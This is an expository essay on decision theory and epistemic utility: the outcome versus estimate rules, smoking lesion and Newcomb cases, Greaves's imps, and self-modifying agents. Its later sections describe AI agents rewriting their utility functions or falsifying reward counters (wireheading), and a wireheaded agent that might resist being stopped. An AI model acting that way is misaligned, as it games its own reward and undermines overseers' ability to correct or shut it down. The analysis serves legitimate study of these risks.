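With pill A, for example, you imagine a future in which your friend is healthy and you are grieving. You can give that future a high score because your friend is healthy.

If you could value only what is already in your mind when you decide, you also couldn't value tomorrow's pleasure, which is no more in your present mind than your friend's recovery is. A defender of the argument who accepts that you can care about pleasure you anticipate has therefore accepted that you can care about something outside your present mind.

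One reader defended the view by suggesting that you might die for others because of the pleasure you get now from thinking of yourself as that sort of person. This may explain why some people make such choices. But a feeling that leads you to choose something need not be your goal in choosing it, as with the mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck.

Another reader objected that an agent only ever has access to its sense data, so any utility function it can compute must be a function of sense data. If it wants to evaluate the world, it has to reconstruct the world from its percepts first. That is true of the percepts the agent has already received. Write h for that history. The agent evaluates an act a as

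Σ P(w | h, a) · U(w)

The result depends on h, because h determines the agent's credences. But U applies to the whole imagined world w, not just to the percepts the agent will receive in it. Two acts that lead to the same future percepts can therefore have different expected utilities. For example, suppose a third pill would leave you with the same memories and hallucinations as pill B, but your friend would live. If you care about your friend, you would prefer this pill to pill B, even though you would never notice any benefit.

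De Blanc's reply doesn't rule out perception-determined utility functions. As one of his critics noted, an agent could coherently care only about the number of paperclips in its field of vision. The reply shows that agents can have other utility functions, but whether people do depends on human psychology.

### Weissman's two options

An agent that values only pleasure gets real pleasure in the experience machine, so it is not deceived about what it values. The program JGWeissman described, which follows the estimate rule, is in a worse position because its designer wanted it to improve the world.

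JGWeissman gives it two options and specifies only the order of the utilities involved. Let us say that option A leaves 10 paperclips and a firm belief that there are 1,000, while option B makes 60 clips, which the program will count correctly. With utility equal to the number of clips, the two rules give:

| Option | Outcome rule: expected clips | Estimate rule: expected later estimate |
|---|---|---|
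| A | 10 | 1,000 |
| B | 60 | 60 |

The outcome rule selects B and the estimate rule selects A. A program that follows the estimate rule may correctly predict that A will leave only 10 clips and still choose it, because the rule ranks the options by a different number.

The program can choose A even when the deception is unreliable. Suppose the false belief takes hold with probability p, and otherwise the program correctly believes that it has 10 clips. The expected later estimate under A is then 10 + 990p, which is more than 60 whenever p is above about 0.05. The estimate rule can also make the program turn down real gains. If a third option, the paperclip version of pill A, would make 200 clips but leave a false belief that there were none, the program would value it at 0.

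The designer's mistake, again, is to have the program rank its actions by what its utility function will return later. The program's actions can affect how accurate its beliefs are, so its search includes actions that would make them less accurate, and it will favour those actions if the errors would raise the value the function returns. JGWeissman notes that a designer might expect the ranking to work because they built the program to have beliefs that correspond to the world.

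### When the two rules agree

The designer's expectation is correct for a large class of actions. Suppose the agent performs act a and then learns one of several possible pieces of evidence e. If it conditionalises, its later estimate will be:

N(e) = Σ_w P(w | a, e) · U(w)

The agent doesn't yet know which evidence it will get, so it averages over the possibilities:

E[N | a] = Σ_e P(e | a) · N(e)

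= Σ_w U(w) · Σ_e P(e | a) · P(w | a, e)

= Σ_w U(w) · P(w | a)

= E[U(W) | a]

The third line follows because P(e | a) · P(w | a, e) is the probability of getting both w and e, and adding this up over every possible e gives the probability of w. The result is the law of total expectation. The present estimate already equals the average of the later ones, so an agent can't expect honest learning to move its estimate in a particular direction.

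Suppose a sealed crate contains either 0 or 100 paperclips, with equal probability. The agent's estimate is 50. If the agent opens the crate, its estimate will become 0 or 100, and the average of those is still 50.

The same holds for an imperfect inspection. Suppose an inspector passes every full crate and a quarter of the empty ones. The probability of a pass is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. After a pass, the probability that the crate is full is (1/2) ÷ (5/8) = 4/5, so the estimate rises to 80. After a fail, the estimate drops to 0. The agent will probably get good news, but the expected later estimate is 5/8 × 80 + 3/8 × 0 = 50, the same as before the inspection. An agent that follows the estimate rule has no reason to seek or avoid this inspection unless it can act on the result.

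The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The act is the same in both expectations, and the later agent takes into account that it performed it.
- The agent keeps the same utility function. Rewriting it would break the link between the two rules in another way.
- The evidence is true, and in each possible world the agent learns exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence.
- The agent's later credences are its present ones conditionalised on the act and on everything it has learned, so it doesn't forget anything relevant.
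- The expectations are finite, unlike the expected payout of the lottery that troubled Bernoulli.

The first assumption allows inspections that change what the agent does next, as long as we treat the whole plan of looking and then choosing as the act. Suppose the agent can take either the crate or 60 clips for certain. Without an inspection, it should take the 60. If it can look first, it will take the crate if the crate is full and the 60 clips otherwise, so its expected later estimate is 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 60 = 80. The expected number of clips under this plan is also 80, so the law holds and the two rules still agree.

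An agent can easily break the assumption about conditionalising without being told anything false. Suppose an assistant passes on the inspector's good reports and holds back the bad ones. An agent that remembers this will take silence to mean that the crate failed, so its expected later estimate will still be 50. But if it arranges to forget that the assistant holds back bad reports, it will keep its estimate at 50 when the crate fails and it hears nothing. Its expected later estimate is then 5/8 × 80 + 3/8 × 50 = 68.75, although the expected contents of the crate haven't changed.

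Option A breaks the same assumption more drastically. The agent keeps its utility function, and we apply both rules to the same act. But the agent is certain that A will leave only 10 clips, so its present credence that there will be 1,000 clips, supposing A, is zero. Conditionalising can't raise a credence of zero, so no evidence that the agent could truly learn after performing A would make it believe that there are 1,000 clips. Its later belief must therefore come from something other than conditionalising on the act and the evidence.

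The later agent's false belief may still be reasonable given what it remembers. It may see a counter that reads 1,000, have no memory of choosing A, and know that such counters are nearly always right. The present agent knows the belief would be false because it still has the information that the later agent will lack.

### Can a program expect to hold a false belief?

One reader of JGWeissman's post objected that a rational agent could never recognise an option like A, because it would have to infer both that A leads to 10 clips and that A leads to 1,000. The reader had in mind a common kind of AI program that stores its beliefs as a list of sentences. For such a program, having "there are 1,000 clips" on the list is the same as believing it. The program cannot mark a sentence as believed but false. If its goal is to have 1,000 clips, anything that adds "there are 1,000 clips" to the list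 will count as achieving the goal.

The reply was that the agent needs to infer both that A leads to 10 clips and that A leads its future self to believe there are 1,000. These don't contradict each other, because the first is about clips and the second is about the agent's future belief. A program can store them as separate entries, just as it could store the fact that some other program is mistaken. The outcome rule uses the first entry, and the estimate rule uses the second.

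The objector still didn't see how a program could work out that it would believe something without already believing it, and asked for an example that didn't involve the program leaving a known error in its reasoning uncorrected. Another participant answered that believing that you believe something is different from believing it, and cited Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

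An everyday example also meets the challenge. Someone who tends to oversleep sets the bedroom clock ten minutes fast, knowing that they will be too drowsy in the morning to remember. In the evening they believe that it will be 7:00 when the clock shows 7:10, and they also predict that they will then believe it is 7:10. Their reasoning that evening contains no error. The error will come in the morning, because they will have forgotten that the clock is fast.

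The objection does hold for an agent that expects to meet the conditions for the law of total expectation. If such an agent is certain that it will later believe in 1,000 clips, it should believe in them now, because its present credence must equal the average of the credences it expects to have. The agent can foresee its own mistake only if it expects to forget something or to have its beliefs changed other than by learning, as it would if it chose option A.

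A program too simple to distinguish a fact from a belief can still choose an option that deceives it. If its predictions about clips are in practice predictions about which sentences will be on its list, it will predict 1,000 clips from option A and choose it without recognising the deception.

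## Choices and beliefs that are evidence about the world

An agent calculates the expected utility of an act by supposing that it performs the act and working out what would follow. The two common ways of doing this lead to the same choice in most decisions, but they lead to opposite choices in a well-known case called the smoking lesion, so "the expected utility of an act" has more than one meaning.

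Imagine that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that some people have a lesion that causes cancer and also inclines them to smoke. This is why smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. (Stern calls a version with a gene in place of the lesion "Big Tobacco's Dream".) You would enjoy smoking, and you don't know whether you have the lesion. Suppose the lesion always causes cancer and nothing else does. Cancer would lower your utility by 100, and the pleasure of smoking would raise it by 10. Your credence that you have the lesion is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't.

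### Two expected values

Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about the world. It weights each state of the world S by the probability of S given the act A:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · U(S and A)

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (10 − 100) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

On this calculation you should abstain. Causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about. Smoking can't give you the lesion, so the theory weights each state by its unconditional probability:

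C(A) = Σ P(S) · U(S and A)

If you think you are as likely to smoke as not, your unconditional credence in the lesion is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This gives:

C(smoke) = 0.5 × (10 − 100) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

C(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

Now smoking is better by 10, whatever your credence in the lesion, because abstaining gives up the pleasure without removing the lesion.

The causal formula works only if the act can't influence the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when it depends on whether he studies. David Lewis avoided this mistake by using states that specify how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its acts. One such state for the student is "I will pass if I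 study and fail if I don't". The smoker's two states are "I will get cancer whatever I do" and "I won't get cancer whatever I do".

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, proposed another version of causal theory, which weights each outcome by the probability that it would happen if the agent performed the act. This requires a fact about what would happen, and if Hájek is right about untossed coins, there often isn't one. Lewis's version doesn't need such facts, because his states can specify the chance of heads instead of the result.

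### The charge of managing the news

Gibbard and Harper described the evidential quantity as the news value of an act and the causal quantity as its efficacy. Learning that you were about to smoke would be bad news, because it would raise your credence in the lesion from 0.5 to 0.8. But smoking would still leave you 10 better off than abstaining. Gibbard and Harper argued that efficacy is the genuine expected utility. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), Lewis complained that evidential theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters the agent can't control. Abstaining gives a smoker better news about the lesion but doesn't change whether they have it.

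Gallow accepts the charge but thinks that causal theory ignores too much. An act can be evidence that the world is already good, and also that the act itself is in a position to do good. On Gallow's view, an agent should ignore the first kind of evidence and take account of the second.

In Jeffrey's theory, an act's evidential expected utility is also how much the agent desires it. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes, causal theorists must therefore hold that a rational agent sometimes chooses an undesirable act when a more desirable one is available. Evidential theorists can count this against causal theory. Causal theorists can reply that hoping to turn out to be someone who abstains is different from having a reason to abstain. You might also hope to learn that your grandparents lived to a hundred, since that would be good news about your own health, but you can do nothing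 to bring it about.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists deny that their theory tells you to abstain. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving, and you have noticed that you have the craving. Your credence in the lesion has then already risen to, say, 0.8, and smoking provides no further evidence. Since the probability of the lesion is now 0.8 whether or not you smoke, the evidential values are:

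V(smoke) = 0.8 × (10 − 100) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

V(abstain) = 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −80

Evidential theory now implies, as causal theory does, that you should smoke. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire from which the agent learns of the lesion.

The defence works if the agent can notice whatever links the lesion to the choice. But people don't always know their own desires, and a lesion might influence the final decision without first producing a craving. Smoking would then still be evidence of the lesion, and evidential theory would recommend abstaining. The defence makes conflicts between the two theories rarer among self-aware agents, but it doesn't show that the theories always agree.

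### Newcomb's problem and the wealth of one-boxers

Robert Nozick published a harder case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. You may take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

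Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility is equal to dollars. The evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Evidential theory recommends taking only the first box, and would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the first contains.

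The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so get richer. At 99% accuracy, they leave with an average of $990,000, while people who take both boxes leave with an average of $11,000. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Most one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them before they chose, and each would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Most two-boxers never had the chance to win a million. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts this reasoning about what each choice would have earned but still argues for taking one box.

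The averages alone can't settle the matter, because they come from people who face different boxes, while the causal theorist compares two things one person could do with the same boxes. Someone who already thinks a correlation gives a reason to act will find the averages decisive, but others will treat them like the better health of non-smokers in the lesion case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists can accept that it is rational, before the predictor makes its forecast, to develop a disposition to take one box, because the disposition would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. They still hold that taking one box is irrational once the forecast is fixed. An agent might therefore have good reason to become one that will later choose badly by its present standards.

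Arif Ahmed has raised other objections to causal theory. In a 2013 paper (PhilArchive), Ahmed presents a case in which the theory violates the principles that motivated it. Ahmed argues that a causal theorist can avoid this only by changing the theory in a way that implies free choice is incompatible with determinism. A 2014 paper by Ahmed and Adam Caulton (PhilPapers) concerns the EPR experiment, in which physicists find correlations between measurements on distant particles. On three of eight possible hypotheses about the experiment, Ahmed and Caulton construct realistic bets for which causal theory conflicts with the observed statistics. These arguments matter because they don't require a mind-reading predictor, but their force depends on disputed claims about free will and quantum physics.

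Andrew Bacon defends causal decision theory from the starting point that the expectation of an act's actual value should guide action. In 2022, Bacon showed that only causal decision theory maximises this expectation. An evidential decision theorist would have to reject his starting point.

### News value is not the later estimate

"Managing the news" could also describe an agent that follows the estimate rule and tries to make its later estimate high. In the original smoking case, the estimate rule and evidential theory recommend the same act. If you smoke and remember it, you will later put the probability of the lesion at 0.8 and your utility at −70. If you abstain, your later estimate will be −20. These estimates equal the evidential values, which follows from the law of total expectation if the agent learns honestly.

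Good news from an unreliable source distinguishes valuing outcomes from valuing one's own expectations. Suppose you can also take a pill that costs 5 and convinces you that a scan found no lesion. Whether you take it is no evidence about whether you have the lesion.

| Act | Causal value | Evidential value | Expected later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −40 | −70 | −70 |
| Abstain | −50 | −20 | −20 |
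| Smoke and take the pill | −45 | −75 | 5 |
| Abstain and take the pill | −55 | −25 | −5 |

A causal agent smokes, an evidential agent abstains, and an agent that follows the estimate rule smokes and takes the pill. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the pill is a loss of 5, because both theories apply the utility function to the world and the pill does not affect the lesion.

An evidential agent would also refuse JGWeissman's false-belief option, since accepting it is evidence that there will be fewer paperclips. News value measures how welcome news of the choice would be to the present agent, which knows about the deception, so the later agent's mistaken satisfaction doesn't count. Evidential and causal theory are therefore both versions of the outcome rule, with different ways of supposing that the agent acts.

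An evidential agent can still behave oddly towards information. Suppose it may look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Once it has seen the contents, its choice gives it no further evidence about them, so it will take both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. Looking therefore has an evidential value of only $11,000, compared with $990,000 for taking just the opaque box without looking, so the agent would pay a large sum not to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

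The agent refuses to look because it expects to have less money if it looks. Its refusal looks like a preference for comfortable ignorance, but the agent would not pay for a false belief that it was rich.

### Emily and the imps

Beliefs can also be evidence about the world, and sometimes they change it. Hilary Greaves described such a case in 2013. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse and may come out to play in a minute. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − x/2. Each therefore has an even chance of coming out if she is certain of the child she can see, and all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

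Greaves used the case to challenge accuracy-first epistemology, the view that accuracy is the fundamental good for credences and that the rules of rational belief are justified because they help us achieve it. Inaccuracy can be measured by squared error, which is the sum, across claims, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false).

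Suppose Emily knows how the children behave and sets her credence about each of the ten to the true chance p. Her expected squared error for each is:

p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p · (1 − p)

Her error about the child in front of her is (1 − x)², so her total expected loss is:

L(x) = (1 − x)² + 10 · (1 − x/2) · (x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

If she believes what she sees, x is 1 and her expected loss is 2.5, or 0.25 for each child in the summerhouse. If she denies that the child is there, x is 0 and her loss is 1, because she is completely wrong about one child and exactly right about the other ten. The loss rises steadily as x goes from 0 to 1, so total denial gives her the most accurate beliefs overall.

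Greaves's original case, which *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* quotes, has n children in the summerhouse. Honest belief has an expected loss of n/4, while denial still has a loss of 1, so denial is more accurate whenever n is more than four. Other measures of inaccuracy may give a different answer for ten children. However, Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017), note that for any measure one can construct a case in which accepting a similar bribe improves overall accuracy by that measure.

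The bribe offers Emily real accuracy. If she only wanted to *think* that her beliefs were accurate, she wouldn't need the imps, since anyone who is certain about everything expects to make no errors. After denying that the child is there, Emily would calculate her loss as 0 from her new credences, although it would really be 1. She might therefore take the bribe because she cares about the truth rather than her own estimate. Yet it seems plainly irrational to deny the existence of a child you can see in front of you.

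### What "expected accuracy" names

In 2006 Greaves and David Wallace argued that planning to conditionalise on new evidence always has higher expected accuracy than any other plan. This seems to conflict with cases in which ignoring the evidence makes one's beliefs more accurate. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* explains that "expected accuracy" means something different in the 2006 argument.

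Let c be the agent's present credences, b the credences it might adopt, and I(b, w) the inaccuracy of b in world w. If we treat adopting b as an act, the natural quantity to minimise, in its evidential form, is:

Σ c(w | the agent adopts b) · I(b, w)

The causal form replaces the evidential supposition with a causal one, and in Emily's case it gives the same numbers. The 2006 argument instead uses:

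Σ c(w) · I(b, w)

This second formula scores b in every world the agent thinks possible, including worlds in which it never adopts b. Carr calls it "nonconsequentialist" because it leaves out any effect that adopting b would have. Suppose Emily believes what she sees and gives each of the ten other children a probability of 1/2. By the second formula, her credences have an expected loss of 2.5. Credence 0 in the visible child and 1 in each of the others has an expected loss of 1 + 10 × 1/2 = 6, so denial is now much worse.

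The second formula gives the sensible answer for Emily, but Carr argues that it can't measure how accurate a person should expect to be. Suppose a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. You start with a credence of 1/2, and conditionalising on this leaves it there. If you hold credence x, your expected squared error will be x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 1/2 and 0 when x is 0 or 1. Complete confidence would make you succeed and complete doubt would make you fail, so either belief would be exactly right.

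The second formula, however, uses your present credences and gives complete confidence an expected loss of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, which is worse than 0.25. You know that your loss would be 0 if you became completely confident, and when you know the value of a quantity, your expectation of it should equal that value. Carr concludes that the second formula evaluates credences as abstract mathematical functions, not as states of mind that someone might be in.

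The first formula has its own problems. If you follow it, you will become certain that you will do the handstand, or certain that you won't, even though the teacher's information favours neither result. Following it can even lead to credences that break the laws of probability. In a variant based on work by Michael Caie, you will do the handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at most 1/2. You do best with credence 1/2 that you will and 0 that you won't. You will then succeed with a total squared error of 0.25, while every pair of credences that adds up to 1 has an error of at least 0.5.

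Carr therefore sees a dilemma. The first formula expresses the aim of accurate belief but conflicts with conditionalisation and the laws of probability. The second fits those rules, but nobody has explained why a person who cares about accuracy should follow it. Caie and Greaves favour the first, while Carr favours the second and concludes that rational belief doesn't aim at accuracy. Carr (2019) extends the argument to accuracy-based defences of the Principal Principle about known chances.

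### Should beliefs fit the world, or the world fit beliefs?

Konek and Levinstein try to keep accuracy as the goal without implying that Emily should take the bribe. They distinguish the act of adopting credences from the state of having them. On their view, an act is good if it causes the world to be as the agent wants, while a state of belief is good if it fits the world as it is, with no credit for having changed the world to fit.

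An example borrowed from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates how desires differ from beliefs. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the shopping list, and beliefs are like the detective's record.

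This view judges Emily's act separately from her state of belief. If she cares only about accuracy, her best act is to make herself deny that the child is there, since this reduces her expected loss from 2.5 to 1. But this is a practical judgement, like deciding to build a particle accelerator because it would lead to more accurate beliefs. Whether her state of belief is rational depends on whether she should think another state is more accurate, given her evidence and the way things now stand. Once she has made herself deny that the child is there, she has conclusive evidence that the child is there and that the other ten will come out. Credence 1 in all eleven claims would have no error, so she should prefer it to her own state, which has an error of 1. If she instead believes what she sees, no other state has a lower expected loss, given the chances she knows.

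She can't move from denial to perfect accuracy, because the chances would change as soon as she believed in the child again. Konek and Levinstein accept this, but they are comparing descriptions of the world as it stands, so it doesn't matter whether she could adopt the more accurate one without changing what it describes.

This account sometimes tells people to have less accurate beliefs than they could have had, so one objection is that its rules don't seem to be a good means to accuracy. Konek and Levinstein answer by comparing two ways to match a birthday present to your partner's desires. You could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want them, or you could pay attention to what she wants and buy that. The pill may produce a closer match, but only the second method produces one in the right way. Beliefs should likewise become accurate by fitting the world.

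The analogy captures what seems wrong with Emily's bribe. But someone who insists on the right kind of match cares about more than the amount of match, and Carr can say that such a person has conceded that accuracy alone doesn't explain the rules. Konek and Levinstein would reply that accuracy is still what makes a state of belief good, and that the restriction follows from judging states instead of acts.

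Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also think that writers in this field have confused two projects, but they draw a more destructive conclusion. Many of the field's results assume Propriety, the principle that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability should expect those credences to be the most accurate. Blackwell and Drucker argue that this principle can't be true in epistemic decision theory as they understand it. It fails in the handstand case, where someone with a credence of 1/2 knows that they would be more accurate if they were certain.

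Another objection is that judging states can leave a person with no rational option. Suppose Alice's insecure boss will promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and won't otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she knows that a different one would fit the facts better. Konek and Levinstein accept that she can't be rational, and compare her to someone choosing between two buttons when the one she doesn't prefer always pays more. The case counts against judging states only if rationality must always be achievable, which they deny.

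The handstand case is harder to explain. Carr uses it against James Joyce, who drew a similar distinction between acts and states. Joyce's distinction allows us to praise an act while criticising the state it produces, but there is nothing wrong with being certain that you will do a handstand when your certainty guarantees that you will. If there was a mistake, it was moving from 1/2 to certainty without evidence that favoured success. Konek and Levinstein's account allows any credence in such a case, because every credence matches the chance it creates. The account can explain why Emily shouldn't deny the child, but not why someone who starts at 1/2 should stay there, as conditionalisation requires.

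## An agent that can rewrite its own utility function

Emily, in the garden of imps, could choose between sets of beliefs. An agent that can edit its own program may also be able to choose what it will want. If a paperclip maximiser rewrote its utility function to give every outcome the highest possible score, its later estimate of expected utility would rise to the maximum, even if all its beliefs about clips were true.

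### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

Under the outcome rule, an agent uses its current goals to judge a change to its own program, including how the change would affect everything it does afterwards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would later destroy the things it now wants to keep, so it has a strong reason to guard against such a change. This argument predicts how the agent would choose, but does not settle whether dropping a goal is irrational.

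As with the paperclip counter, the agent's incentives depend largely on how the designer writes the goal down. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot that stores a count of its wins. The robot has a reason to falsify the count only if its utility function is defined over the count rather than the games.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored. An agent might have the odd goal that its own stored utility function should read zero for as long as possible. It might delete parts of a very large utility function that it never expects to use. Or, in a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, it might deter rivals by visibly giving itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm the agent. Omohundro's later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds bargains made under pressure. A very poor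 system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept changes that preserve some of its goals if it would otherwise be destroyed. In most of these cases, the agent gives up part of its goal because keeping all of it would serve that goal less well.

### Acts that choose the next goal

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model in 2016. At each time step, the agent performs an act with two parts. One part, such as a chess move, affects the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent then receives a percept. It can leave itself unchanged by selecting its current utility function.

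In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next policy directly. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next act for every history of acts and percepts. As part of each act, the agent selects a policy by name, much as a computer runs a program by its file name. Some policies must have no name, because there are always more policies than acts.

At every step, the utility function gives the history so far a score from 0 to 1. The agent adds up these scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so later scores count for less. The maximum total is 1/(1 − γ), reached when every score is 1. With γ = 0.9, this is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

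An agent's behaviour in this model depends on two features of its calculation. It may judge the future by its present utility function or by the one it will have at the time. And when it predicts its later acts, it may assume that its present policy will go on choosing them, or it may recognise that a modified agent will choose differently. Write u_t for the utility function at the present step t, and h_k for the history up to the end of step k. The three kinds of agent maximise the following quantities:

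Hedonistic: E[Σ γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k)]

Ignorant: E[Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k)], assuming that the present policy chooses all later acts

Realistic: E[Σ γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k)], assuming that whatever policy the agent then has will choose them

The sums run over all steps k from t onwards. The hedonistic agent follows a version of the estimate rule in which it can change U′ but not P′. In the original definition, it also assumes that its present policy will choose its later acts, but it behaves much the same if it predicts those acts correctly. The realistic agent follows the outcome rule. The ignorant agent uses the right utility function but is wrong about what its future self will do.

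### The chess player

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its designer wants it to look for good moves. But the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that would set its utility function to 1 whatever happens.

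Suppose honest play scores 0.6 per step, and that after typing the command the agent would play carelessly and score 0.1 per step by the original standard. Typing the command uses a turn, so the score drops immediately. With γ = 0.9, a constant score is worth ten times its value per step.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of giving the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Gives the command |
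| Ignorant | 6 | 6, if it overlooks the lost turn | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Plays on |

In the formal model, the agent can make a good move and modify itself in the same step, so the ignorant agent's tie is exact. The realistic agent would then value the change at 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, still far below 6.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself the constant utility function 1 at every step, whatever it does in the world. Every utility in its discounted sum is then 1, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can exceed that because no utility can exceed 1. If the agent expects to score below 1 at any step without the change, it strictly prefers to make the change.

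Once the agent has rewritten its utility function to give every outcome a perfect score, it has no reason to prefer one chess move to another. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and might be hard to stop. In a milder case, it would be indifferent to being switched off. Both cases are consistent with the model.

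Under Theorem 15, an ignorant agent places equal value on two policies that are identical except for the successors they install at one step. It predicts its later acts from the policy it is evaluating, not from the successor that policy installs, so it predicts the same future for both. It may therefore modify itself at any time, for no reason, into something that plays terrible chess. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they treat it as separate from its environment. For example, an ignorant Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer because it ignores how the damage would affect its later decisions.

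Theorem 16 shows that Omohundro was right about realistic agents. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function u₁, then every policy it later adopts will choose acts that are equally good by u₁. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would make a bad choice after some percept. The model requires the agent to give every possible percept a probability above zero, so the bad choice lowers the expected total utility, if only slightly. The agent could do better by making the same move in the world and installing its first policy instead, so installing the flawed successor can't be optimal. The same argument applies at every later step.

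The theorem allows the agent to change itself in harmless ways, such as switching to a faster program that makes equally good choices. Designers don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage because it would be hard to write a penalty that spared the useful changes.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The realistic agent knows exactly which of its acts would modify it, and how. Everitt and colleagues say that a more general theory should let the agent learn this. Even a rover with a realistic value function might drive into the rock if it hasn't yet learned that a collision would damage its computer.

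The model also assumes that the agent's acts can replace its utility function or its policy, but not the probabilities it uses to evaluate those acts. The theorem does not rule out the chess player tampering with the program that reports its wins, because that would change its percepts but not its utility function.

The theorem also assumes "modification independence", which means that the agent's percepts don't depend on its self-modifications and its utility function doesn't reward or punish them. Omohundro's exceptions break this assumption. A desire for revenge deters rivals only if they can detect it and react, and their reactions make the agent's percepts depend on what it wants. An agent whose goal is about its own stored utility function cares directly about modifications to that function. The exceptions are therefore compatible with the theorem and show why it needs the assumption.

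Finally, the theorem's guarantee covers only the acts the agent actually takes. A later policy may contain disastrous instructions for histories that the agent's choices rule out. These instructions do no harm if the agent never reaches those histories.

### Hibbard's earlier result

Bill Hibbard had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent also chooses an act and its next policy at every step, judging both by its present utility function, and it breaks ties in favour of its present policy. Hibbard proved that such an agent never changes its policy, provided that its discount factor is constant and the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. A strictly better policy would have to make a strictly better choice after some percept, but the agent's present policy already makes the best choice after every percept.

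Hibbard defends the rule about ties by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement. This is sensible, but his result depends heavily on the rule. As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees no difference between one modification and another, so keeping its policy is always tied for best, and under the rule it keeps that policy. Without the rule, it might make any modification. Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties, so it shows that the realistic agent is safe because of what it foresees.

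Hibbard also considers whether the result means that an agent would never improve its model of the world. An agent can't discover a better model by predicting the future, because it would make the predictions with its existing model. It has to find the model that best fits its history, which Hibbard's agent does as part of ordinary learning. It can, however, evaluate a change to its utility function by predicting what the change would lead to and judging that outcome by its present goals.

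### Agents that make small mistakes

The 2016 theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best act. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it only comes close. Suppose that the agent's first choice, including its choice of successor, has an expected total within ε of the best possible. Their Theorem 7 shows that after t steps, its expected loss from then on, compared with its original policy, can be as large as:

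min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The bound grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t is discounted to γ^(t−1) · δ at the start. An agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start can therefore tolerate a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) from step t. The bound stops growing when it reaches the largest possible loss.

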